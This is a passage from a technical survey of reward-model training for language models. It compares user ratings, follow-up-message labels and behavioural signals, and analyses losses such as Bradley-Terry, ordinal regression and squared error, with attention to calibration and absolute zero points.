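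Developers can ask randomly chosen users whether the response did what they needed, rather than relying on volunteers. Many still won't answer. If 30% answer and 80% of those are satisfied, the overall rate could be anywhere from 24% to 94%, depending on how many of the others were satisfied. To narrow this range, the developer could offer some nonrespondents an incentive to answer late and compare their answers with the earlier ones. Weighting the answers by type of task corrects for programmers answering less often than students, but not for annoyed programmers answering more often than contented ones.

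### Star ratings after a conversation

Even when a user answers, a single rating can be hard to interpret. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, studied Gunrock, which won Amazon's 2018 competition for Alexa chatbots. At the end of a conversation, users rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to talk to the bot again. In 3,608 conversations about films, all ten turns long, 44% of users gave a 5 and 11% gave a 1.

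An expert read 50 of the conversations that users had rated 5 and gave 27 of them a 4 or less. Two researchers also compared about 400 pairs of conversations, judging which one was more likely to bring the user back. They agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.83) but contradicted the users' ratings in about a third of the pairs. The share they contradicted was 45% when the ratings differed by one point and 16% when they differed by four.

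Liang and colleagues treated the disagreements as noise and developed a way to clean the ratings:

1. They trained BERT, a small language model, to tell real conversations from copies in which they had replaced one line with a random one. This gave them a measure of how similar two conversations are.
2. They replaced each rating with the average rating of the 50 most similar conversations. They then drew pairs of conversations, took the one with the higher average as the winner, and trained on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula.
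3. They estimated how much each user's rating helped or hurt in predicting the experts' choices on 200 pairs, removed the ratings that hurt, and trained again.

On another 203 pairs, a model trained to predict the raw ratings agreed with the experts 64% of the time. Training on pairs made from the raw ratings raised agreement to 73%, and the full procedure raised it to 89%. Adding the 200 expert-judged pairs directly to the training data, without the cleaning, gave only 75%.

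This is a large improvement in predicting experts' judgments, but the experts saw only the transcript. In one conversation, the bot repeatedly failed to recognise the Harry Potter films, and the user said "stop i gotta go" but gave it a 5. The user may have been polite or careless, or may have enjoyed talking to a clumsy robot. The third step removes ratings like this one as errors. If some of those users were satisfied, the cleaned data understate how much users liked clumsy conversations.

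Different people rated the two conversations in each pair, so part of the disagreement must come from some raters being harsher than others. The averaging in the second step reduces that noise without adding the experts' opinion, so it is the more useful part for estimating satisfaction. Training on pairs leaves the overall level of the final scores undetermined. But the researchers paired conversations at random across the whole collection, so only one constant is unknown, rather than one for each conversation. Ratings from a random sample of users could determine that constant.

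### What users write next

Most users never rate responses, but many send another message. *WildReward* uses that message as a judgement of the response before it. The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of logs that users agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's models.

The researchers first had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, classify 10,000 follow-up messages. It marked 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the response. People who get what they need seem to move on without comment, so neither the 17 to 1 ratio of complaints to praise nor a count of thumbs-down gives the rate of dissatisfaction.

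For the training data, gpt-oss-120b sorted follow-ups into five categories: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement (building on the answer with evident interest) and explicit satisfaction. The researchers relabelled about 12,000 neutral cases as positive because the user had praised a response to a similar request within two turns. They also corrected 572 cases in which users had complained about a justified refusal. They then removed the remaining neutral cases, which left 186,000 labelled responses.

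These rules determine how satisfied users appear to be. The relabelling increased the number of positive cases by 29%, which implies a final total of about 55,000, or nearly 30% of the dataset. In the first sample of 10,000, praise made up only about 6% of the messages that weren't neutral. The instructions for gpt-oss-120b also let it label an unclear message by judging the response itself. Some labels therefore record the model's assessment, with a good response counted as positive engagement and a poor one as rejection, even though the user expressed neither.

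### The ordinal loss

Without the neutral category, each response has a label $y$ from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). The reward model reads the conversation, the request and the response, together called $x$, and estimates three probabilities: that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss adds up the errors on these three yes-or-no questions:

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(y>k)\log P(y>k\mid x) + \mathbb{1}(y\le k)\log\big(1-P(y>k\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

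The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the loss is 0.72 for a label of 3 and 3.32 for a label of 1, because a label of 1 (a rejection) is further from the model's prediction.

The reward score is the expected label,

$$R(x) = 1 + P(y>1\mid x) + P(y>2\mid x) + P(y>3\mid x),$$

which is 2.6 in this example. The formula works because a response with label $y$ is above exactly $y-1$ of the three thresholds.

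The score treats the four categories as equally far apart, because it adds one point for each step, although the training loss makes no such assumption. The score can also hide differences that matter for satisfaction. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 also give a score of 2.6, but they describe a response that users either love or reject. The chance of positive feedback, $P(y>2\mid x)$, is 60% for the first response and 50% for the second. A developer who wants a satisfaction rate should therefore keep this probability as well as the score. The probability only covers users whose follow-up wasn't neutral.

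### What the labels taught the reward model

The researchers compared their reward model, which has 8 billion parameters, with eight others from 2024, most of them trained on large sets of pairwise comparisons:

| Benchmark | WildReward, 8B | Best of the eight others |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
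| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correct answers | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

The reward model trained on WildChat labels did best where correctness decides the winner or style is misleading, as in the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore irrelevant style and length. P[Love] was poor at recognising correct answers, probably because users mostly give hearts for a pleasant tone, while most of the WildChat labels are complaints, many of them about mistakes. Taking the same number of labels from ten times as many users also produced better reward models.

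The 572 corrected refusals make up only 0.3% of the data. With them, the 4-billion-parameter version ranked a proper refusal of a harmful request higher 90.4% of the time, up from 28.5% without them. But it ranked the helpful answer to a harmless request above the refusal only 72.0% of the time, down from 97.0%. Since a few hundred labels changed both results this much, developers should test both harmful and harmless requests after any change to the labelling rules.

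All of these benchmarks compare responses to the same prompt, so they can't show whether the score's absolute value is meaningful. The reported pairwise calibration error (2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, another reward model) can't show this either.

### A test across prompts

The researchers ran one test that compares responses to different prompts. They took WildChat conversations not used for training, labelled the follow-ups as positive or negative, and removed enough negative cases to balance the two groups. This left 948 cases after a manual check. They measured how often a response with positive feedback scored higher than one with negative feedback (the ROC-AUC). Their reward model did significantly better than those trained on comparisons.

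This is better evidence about levels than any same-prompt benchmark, but it calls for caution, partly because the labels came from the same pipeline as the training data. If gpt-oss-120b tends to mark a certain kind of message as positive, or substitutes its own judgment for the user's, the reward model could have learned those habits and scored higher on the test as a result. The other reward models could not have gained this advantage.

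A reward model could also do well by learning which prompts attract thanks and which attract complaints, without judging the response. If people often thank an assistant for recipes and complain about code, giving every recipe a high score would produce a result above 50%. To test for this, the researchers could have compared their reward model with one trained only on the prompts.

The measure depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or adding 10 to each would not change it. Balancing the groups also removed the real ratio of positive to negative feedback. In the manual check, the researchers dropped cases where they thought a complaint reflected personal preference. Those users were still dissatisfied, so the test leaves out some of the dissatisfaction the score should predict.

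### How noisy complaints are

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people try out and compare models. They found feedback in more than half of later user messages, while gpt-oss-120b had found it in 18% of follow-ups. They counted rephrasing a request or asking for missing information as negative feedback, whereas gpt-oss-120b had instructions to choose "neutral" unless the evidence was strong. Such differences in labeling rules could triple the apparent rate of dissatisfaction even if users wrote the same messages.

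Even with a fixed definition, automatic labelling can be inaccurate. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, found only 36% of the feedback that the researchers had marked, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. Stronger models will do better, but changing the labeller can shift the apparent satisfaction rate, much as changing the panel of raters can. Developers can measure the shift by running the old and new labellers on the same past conversations.

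In the LMSYS data, many of the prompts that led to praise came from people who were trying to get a model to do something harmful and encouraged it when it complied. Their praise may well be a correct label for predicting satisfaction, but it is a bad target for training, so the developer needs a separate safety score.

Liu and colleagues also tried to use the content of complaints to improve responses. A stronger model rewrote each criticised response using the user's complaint, and also answered the original prompt from scratch. A reward model given only the original prompt scored the rewrite higher than the new answer 19% of the time. When it was also given the complaint, this rose to 48%. Training on the rewrites helped with short questions written by researchers, but not with longer, more complex ones from real users.

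Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the automatic judges are at fault. On 1,000 real conversations, a large model fixed the problem in 70% of responses without seeing the user's complaint and in 89% with it. A small model did so in 26% and 53%. When only the version that used the complaint fixed the problem, a judge model that didn't see the complaint chose that version 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

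The real-world figures are uncertain because the model's labels for whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (kappa 0.24). On deliberately damaged responses, where agreement was much better (0.81), the judge chose the fixed response 55% of the time for the large model and 81% for the small one. This supports the narrower claim that a judge can miss a fault the user noticed. Replacing users' complaints with a language model's verdicts would then remove some of the most useful labels.

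Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had a model judge whether each piece of feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question, and it found that only 47.9% would. In their example of feedback that wouldn't, someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The researchers exclude such feedback from general training, which is sensible if the aim is a better recipe for the average user. But it should be kept when training a model to predict satisfaction. If one in ten people who ask for a pasta recipe wants it vegan, an ordinary recipe will disappoint about a tenth of them, and a reward model trained without their complaints will overestimate how many users are satisfied.

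### Behaviour without words

The way a conversation unfolds contains information beyond its words. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, asked paid participants to rate about 2,100 of their own conversations with an assistant on a five-point satisfaction scale. The researchers turned each message into a vector that represents its meaning, then calculated features such as how far the conversation drifted from the user's goal, how much the assistant repeated itself and how long people waited. They called the resulting signal TRACE.

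The researchers tested TRACE on each of 76 users in turn, training it on everyone else. Given two conversations with different ratings, TRACE picked the one with the higher rating 68.2% of the time. A language model that read the whole transcript scored 70.0%, and a combination of the two scored 80.2%. The language model did better on requests for accessibility support, where users often say explicitly how satisfied they are, and TRACE did better on brainstorming. Part of the combination's advantage may come from training, since the combination learned from users' ratings while the researchers only adjusted the language model's instructions.

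Drifting from the original goal was associated with lower satisfaction in troubleshooting but had little connection with it in brainstorming, so a reward model that penalised drift everywhere would misjudge brainstorming conversations. The test used only pairs of conversations, apparently from the same user, so differences in how harshly each user rates would cancel out. The accuracy figures therefore don't measure how well TRACE predicts the level of satisfaction.

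Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, studied the AI-written summaries that search engines show above their results. They collected ratings from 1 to 5 through a pop-up question on 6,589 searches and recorded what users did, including how long the summary was on screen, which results they opened and what they searched for next. Spending more than 30 seconds on a page is usually a sign of satisfaction in ordinary web search, but after an AI summary it could mean that the summary left something out or made the user curious about a related topic.

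The researchers trained a language model to decide what each action implied in context and then predict the rating. Its predictions correlated at 0.46 with users' ratings and were off by an average of 1.1 points. In a separate test with an untrained model, including behaviour raised the correlation from 0.35 to 0.41. These predictions are useful for finding searches that probably went badly, but they are far too rough to replace asking the user.

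Users' ratings had correlations of only 0.03 to 0.08 with automatic measures of whether the summary was faithful to its sources, and 0.23 to 0.32 with measures of whether it was relevant to the question. The automatic measures may have been poor, but another likely reason for the low faithfulness correlations is that users answered the pop-up before they could find out whether the summary was true. Users usually send a heart, a thumbs-up or a "thanks" before they can check the answer, too. To learn whether the user who was given the invented refund date is still satisfied, the developer has to ask again after the user has been to the shop.

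## Training a reward model on ratings, comparisons or both

Ratings and satisfaction signals contain information about how good a response is in absolute terms, but a reward model learns this only if its training loss depends on the level of its scores. Squared error on ratings depends on that level, but the Bradley-Terry loss, its common variants and some newer methods whose scores look like ratings do not.

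### What each loss does to the score

Here $h$ is a rating, $\Delta$ is the preferred response's score minus the other's, and $m$ is the strength of the preference (1 for slightly better, 2 for better, 3 for much better).

| Loss | Formula | Level of the score | Gap between two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $(r-h)^2$ | Average rating of such responses | Difference in average rating |
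| Bradley-Terry | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | Free for each prompt | Log-odds of preference |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | $-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$ | Free for each prompt | Wider, above all for strong preferences |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | Free for each prompt | Log-odds, counting a pair $m$ times |

Squared error contains a comparison of its own. If the scores of two responses to a prompt are too high by $e_A$ and $e_B$, then

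$$e_A^2+e_B^2=\tfrac12(e_A-e_B)^2+\tfrac12(e_A+e_B)^2.$$

The first term depends only on the gap between the two scores, and the second depends on how far their average is from the average rating. In the refund example, where both scores are 3 points too high, the first term is 0 and the second is 18. The other three losses have no term like the second, so they leave the constant $c(x)$ undetermined.

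The plain, scaled and margin losses lead to different gaps between the two scores. Suppose a reward model can't distinguish between the pairs in some group. In 70% of them raters find A much better, and in the other 30% they find B slightly better. The plain loss is lowest at a gap of 0.85, which is the log-odds of 70%. The scaled loss is lowest at 1.95 and the margin loss at 3.3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those two gaps would mean that raters prefer A 88% and 96% of the time, respectively. The scaled and margin losses therefore use the strength of preference but lose pairwise calibration.

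In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues introduce the scaled loss and argue that it is safer than a margin loss. If annotators find A much better and the reward model scores it 1 point higher, the order is already right, and the scaled loss is 0.94, compared with 2.13 for the margin loss. If the reward model scores A 3 points lower, the order is wrong, and the scaled loss is 9.15, compared with 6.00. The scaled loss therefore puts more of the penalty on wrong orders.

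### The same responses, rated and compared

Wang and colleagues had ratings and preferences for the same prompts and responses, so they could compare the losses without changing the text the reward model learned from. They started every run from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and tested the trained reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks, each with a prompt, a better response and a worse one. The overall score is the average of the accuracies in four categories.

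| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Squared error on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then plain Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then a margin | 93.0 |
| Ratings first, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |
| Ratings first, then scaled Bradley-Terry on pairs made from the ratings | 92.9 |
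| Scaled Bradley-Terry first, then ratings | 92.2 |

Extrapolation extends the change in the network's weights between the first and second stages further in the same direction, here by a factor of 1.52.

The best rating-based and comparison-based reward models did about equally well on their own, but combining them worked better. Adding pairs made from the ratings did not raise the score above 93.0, while adding the annotators' actual preferences raised it to 93.7, so the gain probably came from extra information in the preferences. This fits the earlier finding that annotators often preferred one of two responses with the same rating.

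All these differences are small. With this many tasks, an accuracy of 93% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, although differences between reward models on the same tasks are somewhat more precise. For each run, the researchers also tested up to four saved versions on RewardBench and reported the best. The two kinds of data also differed in quantity, because the researchers had dropped preferences that averaged zero or varied too widely between annotators.

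Every RewardBench task compares two responses to the same prompt, so $c(x)$ cancels. Even a much larger experiment of this kind therefore couldn't show which data better calibrate the absolute level of a score.

Wang and colleagues call the regression scores well calibrated because they usually stay between 0 and 4, the range of the ratings, where 3 means mostly helpful and 4 perfectly helpful. Staying in range is a weak test, since a reward model that gave every response a 3 would pass it. A more informative test would check whether responses with a predicted rating of 3 average 3 from new raters, separately for different kinds of prompt. HelpSteer2 may not be the best data for learning how ratings differ between prompts, since Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no detectable variation of that kind in its helpfulness ratings.

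### Whether the rating scale survives the second stage

The version of the two-stage reward model with extrapolation does not keep the rating scale, which a developer might hope to combine with the finer distinctions from the comparisons. Its scores for RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one in its pair.

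For each pair, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other by the same amount, so the loss itself does not favor low scores. But a network computes all its scores with the same weights, so an update for one pair also changes the scores of other responses. If those scores drift, no term in the loss brings them back.

Wang and colleagues report the range of scores only after extrapolation, so it is unclear how much of the drift happened during the second stage. If scores moved in proportion to the weights, a response that fell from 0 to −33.5 would have been at about −22 before extrapolation. Networks don't behave that simply, but the second stage had probably already moved many scores well outside the range from 0 to 4.

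A developer also can't tell from the range whether the old scale can be recovered. If every response that once scored 2 now scores about −12, the developer can fit a curve to convert the scores back, but no single curve will work if the shift differs from prompt to prompt.

Training on comparisons first and ratings last would leave the scores on the rating scale, but it reached only 92.2, less than training on ratings alone. Wang and colleagues suspect that the regression began with a very large loss because the Bradley-Terry scores were far outside the range of the ratings.

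Keeping the regression model from the first stage for thresholds and using the final model to rank the drafts may be simpler, but it doubles the computation needed for scoring. A developer could also keep the squared error in the loss during the second stage, so that ratings keep the overall level of the scores stable while comparisons refine the gaps between them. The developer would then need to tune the weight on each loss using a test that is sensitive to level, which RewardBench is not.

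### Learning how much better one response is

The margin and scaled losses both need someone to decide how much more "much better" should count than "slightly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates this from the data, using cut-points like those in the Rasch model but applying them to the gap between two scores.

On a scale with seven grades, from "A is much worse" through "equal" to "A is much better", there are six cut-points. If $s = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$, the chance that the rater's grade lies above a cut-point $\zeta$ is $\sigma(s-\zeta)$. Suppose the cut-points are −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and A scores 2 points higher than B:

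| Grade | Probability |
|---|---|
| A much better | 27% |
| A better | 35% |
| A slightly better | 20% |
| Equal | 11% |
| B better, by any amount | 8% |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the grade that the rater gave. Training adjusts the cut-points along with the network.

If the network scores every training example between the right cut-points, multiplying all the scores and cut-points by the same number greater than 1 lowers the loss, so no finite solution is best. Afsharrad and colleagues prove this and show that the outer cut-points kept growing in practice. They stop the growth with a penalty on the squares of the cut-points. The unit of the scores therefore depends partly on the developer's choice of penalty, and comparing score gaps between two reward models trained with different penalties could be misleading.

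The researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench. The version with symmetric cut-points, which treats "A much better" as the mirror image of "B much better", had the highest overall accuracy in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Its average was 71.1%, compared with 69.4% for the scaled loss and 69.1% for the margin loss. The researchers used one random seed, so some of the individual wins are probably luck.

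The method is mainly meant to predict strength of preference. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted cut-points to reward models already trained with the older losses. The best results were 16.1% for the exact grade and 48.7% for within one grade, and the researchers conclude that later calibration can't replace joint training.

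But those older models did worse than a constant guess. Across all of HelpSteer2, 22% of pairs have a grade of zero and another 33% have a slight preference. If the test pairs are similar, always answering "equal" would be exactly right 22% of the time and within one grade 55% of the time. Properly fitted cut-points should do at least that well, since they could put every pair in the middle grade. The older reward models may have overfitted during eight passes through the training data, which would make the gaps on new pairs very different from those used to fit the cut-points. Fitting the cut-points on fresh data might have given a much better result.

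A second comparison has a similar problem, because it depends on the scale of the scores. When the new reward model misranked a RewardBench pair, it scored the worse response 0.5 points higher on average, compared with 3.8 for plain Bradley-Terry. The researchers describe this as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors. But halving all of a reward model's scores would halve this gap without changing any ranking, and the penalty on the cut-points keeps the new model's scores small. Dividing each error by the model's typical score gap between two responses would make the comparison fairer. The new model did make fewer errors, 282 against 433.

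The cut-points can also compensate for some of the annotators' habits. When the researchers shifted grades by one step to imitate poorly calibrated raters, average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. A panel that chooses "much better" too readily should therefore do little harm to the ranking.

This method doesn't set a zero point for the score of a single response. A gap of zero between two scores means only that the responses are equally good or equally bad. Adding the same prompt-dependent amount $c(x)$ to both scores leaves every probability in the table unchanged, however many grades of preference the raters can choose from.

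### A probability for each rating from 1 to 9

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model, which takes one response and gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. It needs no extra layer, because the researchers prompt a language model for a rating and use the probabilities it gives the nine digits as the next token, rescaled to add up to one. The reward score is the average of the digits, weighted by these probabilities.

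The basic version trains on comparisons. It treats the two ratings as independent draws and maximises the chance that the preferred response draws the higher one:

$$P(A \succ B)=\sum_{i=1}^{9} p_A(i)\sum_{j<i}p_B(j).$$

If A is equally likely to get a 7 or an 8, and B a 6 or a 7, A gets the higher rating in three of the four combinations and ties in the fourth, so the probability that A is rated higher is 75%. That probability is the same if A gets a 2 or a 3 and B a 1 or a 2. Comparisons therefore don't determine where on the scale a pair belongs, even though the scale has fixed ends.

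Comparisons can pull scores toward the wrong values. For any pair, the loss is lowest when the winner scores 9 and the loser scores 1, even if both responses are excellent. If two responses are equally good and the reward model gives them the same probabilities, the loss is lowest when those probabilities are spread evenly over all nine ratings, which gives both responses a score of 5 regardless of their quality.

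In practice, the basic version's scores partly reflect absolute quality, probably because the underlying language model already associates high digits with good work. The prompt encourages this by describing 1 to 3 as bad, 4 to 6 as normal and 7 to 9 as good. When tested on 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses chosen by experts, a version with 32 billion parameters generally scored the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below 5.

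The researchers fix the level more firmly by labelling each response good, normal or bad and changing the probability that training maximises. If raters prefer A but both responses are good, A must get the higher rating and both ratings must lie between 7 and 9. Ratings of 3 and 2 no longer count, even though they are in the right order. When the two labels differ, the researchers allow a wider triangle of combinations, because otherwise training would not push the winner's rating from 7 to 9. They call the method Region Flooding Tuning.

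After this training, scores for the good responses moved to between 7 and 9, and scores for the bad ones to between 1 and 3. In two published examples, the Bradley-Terry model gave correct maths answers scores of 0.03 and −0.96, while the version trained with labels gave them 8.06 and 8.03. On RewardBench responses sorted into good, normal and bad, training with the labels reduced the expected calibration error from 10.6% to 5.2%.

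Unlike accuracy on pairs, these tests measure the level of the score. They still leave out much of what a developer needs to know, because the 200 responses were all clear cases and a threshold for withholding answers matters most for mediocre responses.

The labels give this version a usable zero point, which a developer could place between 3 and 4 if "normal" means acceptable. For general prompts, GPT-4o scored each response on several qualities, and the researchers averaged these scores and divided the averages into intervals for the three levels. They checked maths and code responses against the correct answers and marked the wrong ones as bad. For role-play, six experts assigned the levels, and a label counted only if at least two agreed. The general version's zero point therefore largely reflects GPT-4o's standards and the researchers' choice of intervals, which may not match what satisfies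 a product's users.

Adding labels barely changed overall ranking performance. The 32-billion-parameter version rose from 66.1 to 67.3 on a benchmark of correct answers but fell from 91.3 to 88.9 on RewardBench, and its average over four benchmarks went from 74.2 to 73.9. The researchers also tried a scale from 0 to 9 on which a 6 counted as good instead of normal, and the average changed by only 0.1. They describe this as robustness, but it also shows that these benchmarks depend little on where the zero point is.

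Only some of the data needs labels. In the role-play experiment, the researchers combined 31,000 labelled examples with as many unlabelled general comparisons. Their overall measure, which included how often the top-scoring response was good and the lowest-scoring one bad, rose from 65.4 to 70.2. A developer with a large set of comparisons could therefore label only a sample, preferably with judgements from users.

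### Single scores from written evaluations

In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) train a language model to write an evaluation of a single response that ends with a score. The evaluation follows a rubric that combines general criteria with others generated for the prompt. The model first trains on single-response evaluations built from comparison data, then undergoes reinforcement learning from pairs alone.

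For each pair, the model writes several evaluations of each response, each with a score. An evaluation earns a reward if it scores the preferred response above the other response's average, or the other response below the preferred response's average. The reward is 1.2 if the difference is at most 2 points and 1.4 if it is larger.

Suppose the preferred response gets scores of 8, 7 and 5, and the other gets 6, 6 and 3. The averages are 6.67 and 5. For the preferred response, the reward is 1.4 for the 8, 1.2 for the 7 and 0 for the 5. For the other response, it is 1.2 for each 6 and 1.4 for the 3. If all six scores were 2 points lower, every reward would be the same. Training on pairs therefore doesn't determine the overall level of the scores here either, as long as they stay within the permitted range.

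The score's level must come from elsewhere: what the original language model learned about the meaning of a 7, the initial training and the rubric. An experiment with corrupted data suggests how much the model retains from these sources. Jian and colleagues randomly flipped half of the preference labels, which removes all the information in them. A Bradley-Terry model's accuracy fell to chance, while PaTaRM's dropped and then recovered. The researchers attribute this to averaging over several evaluations and to ranking ability left over from the initial training. Averaging can reduce the harm from random labels, but only the earlier training could have supplied the ability to rank. If this ability can survive reinforcement learning on meaningless pairs, the original level might too, though nothing in the reward preserves it.

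The researchers also trained Bradley-Terry models on the same data:

| | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, 8B | 86.3 | 70.3 |
| PaTaRM, 8B | 84.3 | 78.7 |
| Bradley-Terry, 14B | 89.9 | 70.9 |
| PaTaRM, 14B | 87.2 | 80.3 |

PaTaRM has a large advantage on RM-Bench, but part of it predates the training. Before any of this training, the same language models scored 71.0 and 73.2 when asked to evaluate responses, slightly more than the Bradley-Terry models built from them. PaTaRM was also better at picking the best of eight drafts from a small model, but the 8-billion-parameter version was barely better when the drafts came from GPT-4o-mini.

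None of these tests shows whether a PaTaRM score of 7 means the same for a recipe as for a piece of code. A developer could use the rubric to define a zero point in words, for instance by reserving scores above 5 for responses that a user could act on without changes. Since the reward doesn't measure whether the model follows that definition, the developer would have to compare the model's scores with users' judgements.

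### Choosing data and a loss

The choice depends mainly on whether the score has to mean the same thing for different prompts.

| Intended use | Data | Loss | Zero point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best draft, or train an assistant | Comparisons, with strengths if available | Plain or scaled Bradley-Terry | Not needed |
| Predict how much better one response is | Graded comparisons | Ordinal regression with learned cut-points | None for single responses |
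| Filter a pool of responses to many prompts | Ratings of single responses | Squared error | A point on the raters' scale |
| Withhold unacceptable responses | Satisfied/not satisfied labels from users | Log loss on the predicted probability | Where satisfaction and dissatisfaction are equally likely |
| Estimate the shares of good and bad outcomes | Several grades of satisfaction | An ordinal loss, such as WildReward's | The boundary between two grades |
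| Rank finely and apply a threshold, with few labels | Many comparisons and a labelled sample | Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model with quality labels | The labellers' boundary |
| Give reasons for each score | Comparisons and a rubric | PaTaRM's reward | Only the rubric's wording, so it needs checking |

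## Adding an absolute judgement to comparison data

Developers who already collect pairwise comparisons can get a zero point without switching to ratings. They can include a reference response in each comparison, compare responses to different prompts, or let raters reject every response they see. All three constrain $c(x)$, but only in the last do raters judge whether a response was good enough.

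### A reference response as zero

*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) trained a reward model on comparisons of summaries, then shifted its scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Comparisons leave one unknown constant per prompt, and this shift removes only one of them. With 100,000 prompts, 99,999 remain, because some references could still score 3 and others −3 while the average stays at zero.

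To remove them all, subtract the reference's score separately for each prompt:

$$r_0(x,y) = r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}).$$

Both terms contain $c(x)$, so it cancels. The new score is the log-odds that raters prefer the response to the reference. A score of 0 means that half of the raters prefer the response.

Whether a score of 1 is good depends on the reference. Suppose the reference for the miles question is a correct answer, while the reference for the refund question invents a date, as the responses to that question do. If 73% of raters prefer response A to the reference on each question, both responses score 1, and a cut-off at zero accepts the refund response despite its invented date. Subtracting the reference's score removes the unknown constant but makes the result depend on the reference's quality, which is also unknown. This is probably also why subtracting the average score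 of extra responses made Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's selection worse, since the quality of those responses depended on how well the generator could answer each prompt.

A very poor reference also makes the scores less precise. With 50 comparisons, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.28 if raters are evenly split between a response and the reference, and 0.65 if 95% prefer the response.

Image quality researchers have a better reference, because every compressed picture has an undistorted original. *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale* (2019) describes fixing every original at zero, so that distorted versions get negative scores. One unit on the scale is the gap at which 75% of people choose the better version. Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues warn in the paper that errors accumulate with distance from the reference. If people compare each version only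 with the next one, four steps that each have a standard error of 0.3 combine to give a standard error of 0.6.

AI responses have no undistorted original to serve as a reference. An expert's answer is the nearest equivalent, but its quality varies between prompts and an assistant may beat it. A developer can get a meaningful zero by asking several people whether each candidate reference is acceptable and keeping only the borderline ones. Those people's absolute judgements then determine the zero point, and the comparisons place the other responses around it.

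### Comparing responses to different prompts

Raters could also compare responses to different prompts directly. Most would prefer a correct miles conversion over an invented refund date. The score difference for this pair contains $c(x_{\text{miles}}) - c(x_{\text{refund}})$, so the two constants can no longer vary independently. Once enough comparisons link all the prompts, only a single constant shared by all of them remains undetermined, as in chess ratings. Subtracting 10 from every score still doesn't change any prediction, so even these comparisons can't show whether the best response in the pool is acceptable.

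The most useful links are between responses of similar quality. If all 100 raters prefer the conversion, the gap could plausibly be anything above about 3.5. For this reason, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses with fairly close scores.

Sun and colleagues also argue that cross-prompt comparisons produce better labels. Two responses from one model to one prompt are often about equally good, so a rater's choice between them is close to random. *SoliReward* (2025), a study of reward models for generated video, also describes raters having to break ties between similar candidates, which adds noise. Responses to different prompts tend to be further apart in quality, because the average quality of responses also varies between prompts. In Sun and colleagues' calculations, doubling the variance of these quality gaps raises the share of correctly labelled pairs from about 67% to 73%.

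To test this, the researchers generated responses with six open language models to prompts from two public datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. A strong existing reward model, with added noise, labelled 40,000 pairs for each setting in place of annotators. They trained new reward models on these labels and used the models to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt. The strong reward model scored the picks higher when the training pairs had come from different prompts.

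Cross-prompt pairs helped more when the same-prompt responses were similar. When the researchers paired the two middle-ranked of ten responses, same-prompt training often produced reward models of little use, and cross-prompt pairs helped a lot. When they paired the best response with the worst, cross-prompt pairs helped less. Randomly chosen pairs were about as close in score as the middle-ranked ones, so ordinary comparison data probably has the same problem.

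However, $c(x)$ cancels when the test is to pick the best of 500 responses to one prompt, so the experiment shows that cross-prompt pairs can improve rankings but doesn't test whether they put different prompts on a common scale. The strong reward model may also have learned from same-prompt comparisons, in which case its own levels were partly arbitrary and the model trained on its cross-prompt labels learned them too.

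Cross-prompt pairs were also no harder for the simulated annotator than same-prompt pairs with the same gap, but they might be harder for people. In the calculation above, the improvement from 67% to 73% disappears if comparing across prompts makes raters' noise 41% larger.

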